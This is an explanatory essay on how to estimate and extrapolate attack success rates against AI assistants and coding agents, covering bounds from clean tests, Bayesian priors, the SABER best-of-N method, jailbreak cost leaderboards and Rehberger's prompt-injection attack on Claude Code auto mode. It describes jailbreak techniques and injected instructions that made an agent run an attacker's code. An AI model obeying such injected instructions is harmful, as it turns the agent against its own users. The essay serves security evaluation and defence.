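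For each model, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are. The data are not enough to choose between these bounds, because the correlation ρ cannot be estimated when every result is the same. If the attempts were as correlated as the mail assistant's, the effective sample size would be about 320 and the bound about 0.9%. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives a bound of about 0.7%.

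The choice matters less to a buyer worried about persistent attackers, because the ASR at 10 could be as high as about 4% either way, provided that the scenarios are a fair sample of the ones that matter. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 0.4% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 4% of the time. If all ten attempts at a scenario always end the same way, ten attempts succeed no more often than one, and the bound for both is 4%.

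The evaluation is weaker evidence for the conclusion Anthropic draws from it, that auto mode itself reduces the risk. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against the company's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, this would be two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes occurred with it off.

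Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts (42 of 720) with Codex's automatic review on, and in 19.03% when the agent had full access. The 42 successes could have come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as five. If they came from five, and the two products were equally secure, all five would have counted against Codex about one time in 32. That is still evidence that Claude Code is more secure, but much weaker evidence than 42 successes against zero suggests. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review shortly before the article appeared, which could change the result.

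The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not among those reported, so every model in the comparison faced attacks prepared for a different target. But a real attacker can subscribe to the current product and practise on it. Both agents used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions, which might have lowered the success rates. Within three weeks of the announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported success rates of 60–80% in a small sample with an attack aimed at the product.

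### Estimates that start from a prior

An upper bound is awkward for a firm that has to put one number into its risk calculation. A Bayesian estimate supplies one, at the price of an explicit starting assumption. The firm first describes what it believed about the success rate before the test, usually as a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. These work like imaginary earlier results: a successes and b failures. After s real successes in n trials, the distribution becomes

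Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

and its mean, the firm's new estimate, is (a + s) / (a + b + n).

With no successes in 72 scenarios, the estimate depends heavily on the value of a. The table shows four starting assumptions about the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The first two are standard ways of expressing ignorance. The other two are invented examples. One represents a sceptical buyer who has seen similar products fail in about 10% of scenarios, and the other represents a confident buyer who has seen them fail in about 1%.

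| Prior | Mean before the test | Mean after 0 of 72 | 95% probability that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| Confident, Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The last column gives a probability statement about the rate itself, which is what people often think the rule of three gives them. The estimates differ by a factor of almost four, and even those from the two "ignorant" priors differ by a factor of two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the same point about medical risks, and concludes that analysts should put what they know into the prior instead of looking for a neutral one. For a new version of an AI system, that could include results for the previous version and for competing systems, discounted for how much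 they differ from the new version.

A few successes reduce the disagreement between priors. For the mail assistant's three successes in 60 scenarios, the first three priors in the table give estimates between 5.7% and 6.5%. The confident buyer still arrives at 2.5%, because that buyer's prior counts as 100 imaginary scenarios and the test had only 60 real ones.

Some firms will prefer to enter the upper bound in their calculation to be safe. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* shows that multiplying several such bounds compounds the pessimism, making the product far more cautious than the 5% attached to each bound suggests. If two independent quantities each have a 5% chance of exceeding their bounds, the chance that both do is only 1 in 400. A firm that wants a cautious final figure should carry the full distributions through the calculation and apply caution only to the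 result.

### How far a clean result should move a buyer

Kaur's method leaves the prior to the reader and measures how far a test result should shift it. It compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system is unsafe and fails at rate p_u; under the other it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate, p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable:

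Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The new odds that the system is unsafe equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more reassuring the result.

Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, assuming an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one. The table also shows how the result would change the belief of a buyer who initially thought the system was equally likely to be acceptable or unsafe.

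| Failure rate if unsafe | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Buyer's probability that the system is unsafe | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 50% → 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 50% → 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 50% → 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 50% → 49.9% | 460,514 |

Zero failures in 520 prompts is strong evidence of safety in the first row but very weak evidence in the last. In the last row, failures are rare even if the system is unsafe, so a test of 520 prompts could easily produce none.

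The last column comes from solving for n. To bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

which is roughly −ln τ / (p_u − p_s) when both rates are small. The threshold should depend on the cost of a mistake. If using an unsafe system would be 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, and the buyer starts at even odds, τ should be 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 1%, and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

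A budget therefore limits what a clean result can prove. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in belief that one result can produce within a given budget. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of a bigger benchmark.

The same reasoning applies to the 72 clean scenarios from Trajectory Labs. They cut the odds that attacks would work in 10% of scenarios rather than 5% by a factor of almost 50, but only halve the odds that attacks would work in 2% rather than 1%.

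### One failure against a clean sheet

Security engineers tend to think that a single successful attack outweighs any number of failed ones. Kaur finds that this depends on the failure rate in question. If the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.54, while a clean sheet multiplies them by 0.77. The failure moves belief further. The two results carry equal weight at an unsafe rate of about

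ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5 this crossing point is 0.133%. At higher rates the clean sheet is the stronger evidence, and at lower rates the single failure is.

At an unsafe rate of 1%, a buyer would expect about five failures in 520 prompts from an unsafe system and two or three from an acceptable one, so a single failure counts in the system's favour. The same is true at any unsafe rate above about 0.27%, which is twice the crossing point. Kaur writes that a clean sheet carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure at 1%, but both results point towards safety at that rate. A single failure counts against the system only at unsafe rates below 0.27%, and a clean sheet outweighs it there only if the rate is above 0.13%.

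A reproducible failure also shows that the system can fail in that way, a possibility that a test with no successful attacks cannot rule out. Suppose a tester gets the mail assistant to send the firm's payroll to an outside address more than once. The firm now knows that such a leak is possible, and can decide whether to give the assistant access to the payroll without knowing the exact failure rate.

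### Tests that cannot tell strong systems from weak ones

The same reasoning applies to red teaming if we replace the two failure rates with a procedure's success rates against unsafe systems, q₁, and acceptable ones, q₀. How much a result proves depends on the gap between these rates. If a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones runs one campaign and fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds by the same factor, if unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts.

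A red team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones has a high attack success rate, but neither its successes nor its failures help a buyer decide which kind of system they have. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team.

The newer version of Shade broke all 40 coding scenarios with Opus 5, with or without the protective probes, so only the success rate per attempt showed that the probes had an effect. A test in which no attack ever succeeds also can't show whether a protection has an effect.

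A provider can guard against this with a positive control, a system known to be weak that faces the same attacks. If the mail assistant's 60 scenarios also failed against a version with its safeguards removed, a clean result for the finished product would prove little. The Trajectory Labs scenarios have a partial control in the 19% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. That rate shows that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against a weak Claude model. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the success rates against them.

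Red teaming also changes what counts as a trial. When an expert sends a hundred messages and adjusts each one based on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the messages aren't independent. A second trial has to start over without using anything learned in the first. Kaur considers miscounting these trials the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in their own favour.

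### Bounds over a specified set of conversations

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of some larger population, but most test sets are just lists that somebody wrote. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

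One remedy is to define the population first and then draw from it at random. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, do this for conversations in which a user tries to extract dangerous information. Their method, C3LLM, starts from a forbidden request in HarmBench and uses other language models to write 100 milder questions around it. For a request about building a bomb, one of these might ask about Alfred Nobel's contribution to history. A program links questions that are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates, then generates five-question conversations using a random rule the researchers specified.

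They used four such rules. The first picks each question independently and puts a jailbreak in front of it with a probability of 20%. The second moves between linked questions, and the third does the same but must end on a question close to the forbidden request. The fourth adapts, moving towards the forbidden request when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. The University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, a plain-language account of the project, describes an attacker who asks independent questions as the least capable and one who steers adaptively as the most capable.

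For each combination of request and rule, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval. The interval assumes independent trials, which holds here because each conversation is a fresh draw from the same distribution. These are the median intervals for 40 requests about cybercrime, for three of the six models tested.

| Model | Independent, with jailbreaks | Linked questions | Linked, ending near the target | Adaptive |
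|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

The choice of rule greatly affects the results, and the direction of the effect differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst when the conversation led up to the target, while DeepSeek-R1 did worst against independent questions with jailbreaks. This difference would not be visible in a single figure for "cybercrime risk".

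With 50 conversations, the method is much better at proving danger than safety. DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 72% is strong evidence of danger. But Nova Premier's 0–7% is the best interval any system could get, because it is the result when all 50 attempts fail. Lowering the upper end to 1% would take about 370 conversations for each request and rule, all without a success.

Wang and colleagues also compared their lower bounds with the success rates from fixed tests on the same questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the bound exceeded the single-question rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 cybercrime cases, and exceeded the rate for fixed five-question conversations by that margin in 22 of the 160. They call the comparison rough because the tests measure different things, but it suggests that single-question tests can badly understate the risk in a longer conversation.

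The mail assistant's provider could apply the same idea by writing a program that generates hostile emails at random, with stated proportions of goals, disguises and writing styles, and publishing the program with the interval. A buyer could then see exactly which emails the interval applies to. The interval would still apply only to attackers who choose their emails the way the program does. An attacker who finds an email that works and keeps sending it can succeed far more often than the upper bound.

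## How likelihood grows with the attacker's effort

The mail assistant's provider stopped after ten attempts at each scenario, but sending another email takes an attacker almost no effort, and a criminal who wants the firm's files might send a hundred. The firm therefore has to extrapolate the ASR at 100 attempts from the results for ten.

The simplest method assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same probability of success, p. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives

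ASR at N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1% and N = 100, the result is 63%. But the formula assumes that all scenarios are equally hard, and the mail assistant's results show that they aren't. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, we would expect ten attempts per scenario to produce at least one success in almost six of the 60 scenarios, but only three had any. With equal rates, the six successes would fall in three or fewer scenarios only about once in 4,000 tests.

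When scenarios differ in difficulty, attacks succeed early in the easy ones, and further successes there add nothing to the count. The remaining scenarios are harder than average, so growth slows. The formula gives the highest ASR at N that an average rate of p allows. The lowest is p itself, which occurs if attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never in the rest. An average rate of 1% is thus compatible with an ASR of 1% to 63% at 100 attempts.

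### Three readings of the same test

The table shows three assumptions about the mail assistant that all match its average of 1% per attempt.

| Assumption | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 | ASR at 100 | ASR at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% success rate | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Success rates follow a Beta distribution | 1% | 5.0% | 12% | 18% |
| Three scenarios have rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the other 57 are immune | 1% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

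The Beta distribution, used earlier to express a buyer's beliefs before a test, here describes how success rates vary between scenarios. The best fit to the mail assistant's results is α ≈ 0.035 and β ≈ 3.5. With these values, about three quarters of scenarios have a success rate below one in 10,000, while a few are as weak as the three in which attacks succeeded.

The provider's results already rule out the first assumption, but they fit the other two about equally well. To tell those two apart, the provider should make another 90 attempts at each of the 57 scenarios in which nothing worked. If the Beta distribution is right, attacks should succeed in about four of them. If the 57 are immune, attacks will succeed in none, a result that the Beta distribution would produce less than 2% of the time. This takes 5,130 attempts, over eight times as many as the original test, but an automated attacker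 can make them. Testing more scenarios with ten attempts each would hardly help, because the two predictions for ten attempts are so close.

### The SABER method

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues, supplied an early empirical law for repeated attempts. The attack randomly changes letters and capitalisation in a forbidden request and resubmits it until one version works. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose in a regular way,

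−log(ASR at N) ≈ a N^(−b)

so that a plot of one side against N on logarithmic scales is close to a straight line. The slope differed from one combination of attack, model and judge to another, and the law gave no way to know it in advance.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar law from the differences between requests. Their method, SABER, starts with n attempts at each request and counts the successes, k. It assumes that each request has its own fixed success rate and that these rates follow a Beta distribution. The probability of k successes in n attempts is then

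Pr(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n and B is the beta function. A computer searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Because the method fits the counts and not the observed rates, it doesn't treat a request that survived ten attempts as unbreakable.

Averaging the probability of N failures over the fitted distribution gives the share of requests that are still unbroken:

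1 − ASR at N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is approximately

1 − ASR at N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

When the success rate is close to 100%, this agrees with the earlier law, and b is the same as α. The value of α sets the speed of growth. With an α of 0.5, ten times as many attempts leave about a third as many requests unbroken. With the mail assistant's 0.035, they leave 92% as many. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

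Their preferred version, the anchored estimator, starts from the rate measured at n attempts and uses only α from the fit:

ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

For the mail assistant, this gives 1 − 0.95 × (10/100)^0.035, or 12.4%. The exact formula gives 11.6%. They differ because the approximation is meant for larger values of n, and the paper's correction for small values removes the difference. The estimate is still imprecise because it depends on three weak scenarios. The paper's method for confidence intervals gives a range from about 5% to more than 20%, even if the measured 5% at ten attempts is taken as exact.

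### How well SABER predicts

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They tried every combination of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges, and used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Across the twelve combinations, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The largest error was about six points, where the predicted rate was 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%.

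The comparison method took each request's observed rate as its true rate, and its average error was 12.04 points. It underestimated the result in eleven of the twelve combinations and was exact in the other, where attacks succeeded on every request. It went wrong by treating requests with no success in 100 attempts as permanently safe, although attacks on many of them succeeded within 1,000. The third row of the mail assistant's table makes the same assumption about the 57 unbroken scenarios, so the experiment is a reason to prefer the 12% estimate to the 5% one.

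It's a limited reason, because the systems in the experiment were much weaker than the mail assistant. By 1,000 attempts, even the least successful combination had broken 72% of the requests. The experiment doesn't show how the method performs when nearly every scenario withstands every attempt.

SABER also works with less data. Using ten attempts per request, it predicted a rate of 93.05% at 50 attempts for one combination, while the comparison method predicted 70.57%. The measured rate was 93.3%. Cutting the requests from 159 to 40 raised SABER's average error from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. Many providers could therefore apply SABER to results they already have, as long as they kept the count for each scenario.

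The ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts here too. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random text changes initially succeeded less often than an attack program trained to write misleading suffixes, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

The formula can also give the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. For one combination, Feng and colleagues predicted that breaking 95% of the requests would take 466 attempts, and it took 484. For the mail assistant, reaching 50% would take about 900 million attempts at each scenario, compared with 69 if every scenario had a 1% success rate on each attempt. The larger number has no practical meaning, because any attacker would change methods long before reaching it, but the difference shows how much the answer depends on the assumed spread of success rates across scenarios.

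### What the extrapolation assumes

The Beta distribution may have the wrong shape. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the model to another jailbreak and found that one Beta distribution could not fit the results. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, a long tail succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts. The researchers therefore added a group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero. With this extension, which Feng and colleagues also describe, the ASR at N levels off at the share of requests that can be broken. The mail assistant's 57 immune scenarios are an extreme case. No finite test can distinguish an immune scenario from one that succeeds once in a million attempts, but the difference is small for a firm worried about a hundred emails.

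*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow the power law cleanly. Earlier work had found that growth becomes exponential at large N, which the paper says may be an effect of small test sets. Any test set has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the chance that every attempt on that one has failed shrinks by a constant factor with each new attempt. Extrapolating to ten times the tested number of attempts, as Feng and colleagues do, is easier to defend than extrapolating to a thousand times.

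SABER also treats the attack, the model and the judge as a single process, so a false alarm by the judge counts as a successful attack. With the invented judge in the mail assistant example, the chance of at least one false alarm in a perfectly safe scenario rises from 4.9% in ten attempts to 39% in 100 and 99% in 1,000. Before publishing an ASR at 100, the provider therefore needs someone to confirm at least one success in every scenario it counts as broken.

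The method also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next and keeps trying the same scenario. Feng and colleagues show that if each attempt instead uses a new scenario drawn at random, the simple formula applies, with the average success rate as p. For the mail assistant, 100 attempts at one scenario have about a 12% chance of at least one success. With randomly chosen scenarios, the chance rises to 63% because the attacker has more chances to find a weak one. The 63% figure holds whichever row of the table is right.

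The attacker's freedom to switch routes matters as much as persistence. An attacker who wants the payroll file could hide the instructions in an invoice, a meeting invitation or a job application. If the provider tested these as separate scenarios, the ASR at 100 for one of them understates the chance that a campaign using all three will succeed. A provider can avoid this by grouping scenarios by goal and reporting how often an attacker with a fixed budget reaches each goal by any route.

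### Published rates at several attempt counts

Published results also show slower growth than the simple formula predicts. The table applies the formula to four results from Anthropic's system cards, using the rate for a single attempt as p.

| Model and test | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Predicted from one common rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
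| Opus 5, coding, older Shade, no probes | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, older Shade, with probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 27.5% |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 are now mainly of historical interest. If every scenario had been equally weak, the attacker would have reached a 79% success rate in eight attempts, but it needed about 200. The attack clearly worked at once in some scenarios and met more resistance in others. VentureBeat reports that with safeguards on, the success rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%, so the attacker still succeeded more often than not.

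The last row of the table is weak evidence because Anthropic rounded the 0.1%. The true single-attempt rate could be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.15%, so the predicted rate at 15 attempts would be between 0.7% and 2.2%. When rates are this low, providers should publish the counts.

A success rate measured at one fixed number of attempts can show progress between models, but not how risk grows with more attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark in July, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. A buyer cannot extend either figure to 100 attempts without a rate for at least one other number of attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives two rates for a benchmark of 19 scenarios, 0.1% with one attempt and "near-zero" with 100. The single-attempt rate is a large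 improvement on Opus 4.6's, which was about 18%, but "near-zero" could mean that attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios or in one.

Secondary reports sometimes don't make clear whether a success rate is per attempt or per scenario. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding, next to the words "200 attempts/scenario". The result is excellent if 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken after 200 attempts, but if it is the share of attempts that succeeded, the ASR at 200 attempts could be as high as 56%.

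VentureBeat's comparison showed that other providers publish less about repeated attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes OpenAI results with low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for attacks made through tools and outside content. That difference matters for a mail assistant, which is attacked through outside content, but it doesn't show how failure rates change with the number of attempts. A buyer who expects persistent attackers should ask for the results of each scenario at one, ten and 100 attempts.

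### Effort in hours and skill

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort when attempts take different amounts of work. Sending a request again with random capital letters takes a fraction of a second, while an expert may spend a day preparing one email. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood and colleagues proposed borrowing from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by its mean time to failure. Time alone means little in security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. They suggested replacing time with the attacker's effort and using the mean effort to the next breach.

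If the chance of a breach is the same for every unit of effort, the probability of a breach after effort e is

1 − exp(−e/m)

where m is the mean effort needed. An attacker who needs 40 hours on average would succeed within ten hours about 22% of the time.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) had students break into a real computer system, recorded their progress, and proposed that an attack has three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and achieve little. They then work through known methods and make most of their breaches. When those methods run out, they have to invent new ones, and breaches become rare again. In the middle phase, the time between breaches roughly followed the exponential pattern, so the formula above suited that phase. The formula would overestimate the success of attackers who have used up the known methods, much as a common success rate does for the mail assistant.

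The same formula can give a lower bound on the mean effort from hours of unsuccessful attacks. Bounty hunters spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three then gives, with 95% confidence, a mean effort of at least about 333 hours for people of the same skill working in the same way. A gifted attacker may need far less time, as the disputed bypass soon after the launch suggests.

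Attacker skill should be measured separately, and the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, provides a way to do this. Evaluators rate the "attack potential" needed for an attack by adding up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access and equipment. The certificate states the level of attacker that the product resisted. This rating helps a firm see which attackers it has to worry about, but it is not a probability. An attacker needs only an email address to reach the mail assistant and an ordinary computer as equipment, so the required level depends almost entirely on time, expertise and knowledge.

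The cost of an attack in dollars combines these factors into a single number, and bounty prices are a rough guide to that cost. If researchers regularly sell a provider working attacks for $5,000 each (an invented price), a criminal with $5,000 can probably obtain one too. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because the attack may be difficult or the reward may be too small to interest anyone.

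### The cost of breaking safeguards

Automated attackers have made it possible to measure the cost of a breach directly. AInauten, a news site, describes a benchmark called Adversarial Cost to Exploit, which measures how much an attack program spends on model usage before it breaches an agent. Among six inexpensive models tested in identical agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost the most to breach, at an average of $10.21, followed by GPT-5.4 Nano at $1.15. The other four each cost less than a dollar to breach.

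The most detailed cost figures come from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research non-profit FAR.AI. The researchers measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They collected 67 known techniques, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority and text encodings, and drew 1,000 random combinations from more than 100 million possible ones. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

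Because testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. They repeated the selection with 24 requests, then ran the remaining combinations on all 72. The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

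Timm and colleagues calculate the cost in two ways. The simpler one divides the total spending on a model by the number of jailbreaks found. The other estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one, by multiplying three quantities:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The calculation assumes that the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and runs the full check of 103 only if the combination looks promising. The estimate also gives near-identical jailbreaks less weight than distinct ones, because an attacker is less likely to find any of ten versions of one trick than any of ten unrelated tricks.

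| Model | Spending per jailbreak found | Cost of finding one, with quick checks | Cost of finding one, without quick checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–206 | $719–954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–581 | $1,900–6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges cover the domains that had a jailbreak. The random search found no biology jailbreak for any of the four models, so the biology figure is over $14,200 for all four.

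The $14,200 is a lower bound from the rule of three, and it would have been about twice as high if the researchers had tried twice as many combinations without success. The bound is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which of them is stronger. It also applies only to the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spends a tenth of that would still succeed about 10% of the time.

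FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a more than hundredfold gap in cost between the weakest and strongest models, from $58 to over $14,000. These two figures come from different calculations. If the same calculation is applied to both models, the lower bound for the strongest is still about 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok, the weakest, depending on the domain.

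The cost of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker with the expert's experience would therefore have to try far fewer combinations. Skipping the quick checks multiplies the typical cost for Grok by more than five. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

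The amounts cover the price of using the model but not the attacker's time or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, and according to the announcement they are not market prices. The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The automated judges missed about 24% of the successful responses in a hand-labelled sample, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher.

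### What a buyer can do with a cost

Unlike a success rate, the cost of an attack can be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose that finding an email that makes the mail assistant leak files costs $300 on average, and that a criminal can sell the firm's customer list for $2,000 (both figures are invented). The attack would be profitable, so the firm should expect someone to try it. If the list were worth only $50, an attacker targeting only this firm would lose money.

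But an attacker is rarely limited to one victim. Anyone can subscribe to the same assistant, develop the email on a private copy, and send it to every firm that uses the product. With 100 victims, the $300 comes to $3 each, and even the $50 list is worth stealing. A firm should therefore compare the cost of finding an attack with the total value of the targets it would work on. It should count only the value of its own data if its set-up is so unusual that an attacker would have to develop a new attack for it. A firm can't use the leaderboard's costs in this comparison for the mail assistant, because they are for jailbreaks in a chat window, not instructions hidden in email.

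The firm can also turn a cost back into a probability if it guesses the attacker's budget. The formula for hours also works for dollars if the attacker searches without learning. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro typically costs $393, so an attacker with $100 would find one about 22% of the time. For the mail assistant, with its invented cost of $300, the same budget gives a probability of about 28%.

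Attack costs go out of date quickly. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was as weak or weaker in the other four domains. By September Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. The cost of attacking the same model can also fall when usage gets cheaper or attackers improve, as Shade did with further training. A firm should record the model version, the attack tool and the date next to any cost it uses, and ask for a new figure when one of them changes.

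## Attacks the test did not contain

The intervals and bounds so far apply only to attacks chosen the way the tester chose them. The mail assistant's interval of 1% to 14% is for scenarios like the provider's 60. If all 60 hide instructions in the body of an email, the interval doesn't cover an attack that arrives in a calendar invitation, even if the provider tests another 6,000 emails.

A short formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a share w of the firm's attackers use a kind of attack that was absent from the test, and that their campaigns succeed with probability r. The other attackers' campaigns succeed with probability q. Then

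chance that a campaign succeeds = (1 − w) × q + w × r

The provider measured only q, which was 5% for ten attempts. If one attacker in ten uses a new kind of attack that works 60% of the time (both figures are invented), the total is 10.5%, and the untested attacks account for more than half of it. A larger test of the same kind narrows the interval around q but gives no information about w or r.

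The share w can also change quickly because attackers, unlike the disease in a drug trial, respond to results. An attacker who finds a method that works will use it on every target, and others will copy it.

A product can pass a fair test and still be compromised by a determined attacker. Suppose one attack idea in 100 works reliably on a product. A tester who tries 72 ideas at random has a 48% chance of seeing them all fail. An attacker who keeps trying new ideas until one works will need about 100 on average, and can then reuse that idea and succeed nearly every time.

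### Rehberger's attack on auto mode

Something similar happened to the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attacks in its 72 scenarios. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had written that layered defences could reduce prompt injection by unseen attacks to approximately zero. Rehberger wanted to see whether an attack aimed at the product would also fail. He published his findings on 26 August 2026, 19 days after Anthropic's announcement.

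The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger ran three variants of his attack five times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, with success rates between 60% and 80%. The user only had to ask for a summary of a web page. When an attack succeeded, code that Rehberger had chosen ran on the user's computer and opened the calculator as harmless proof.

Five runs per variant leave the success rate very uncertain. Three successes give a 95% interval of 15% to 95%, and four give 28% to over 99%. Together, the three variants must have succeeded in 10 or 11 of 15 runs, so if they are about equally effective, the lower bound for all of them is about 38% or 45%. Even the lowest of these bounds, 15%, is far above the 4% upper bound from the 72 clean scenarios. The exact rate matters little to a victim, because an attacker who fails can try again.

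The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs estimated how often a set of attacks prepared against an older model would succeed, while Rehberger estimated how often one attack succeeds once a skilled person has built it for this product. He called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Neither result shows how many real attackers would build such an attack.

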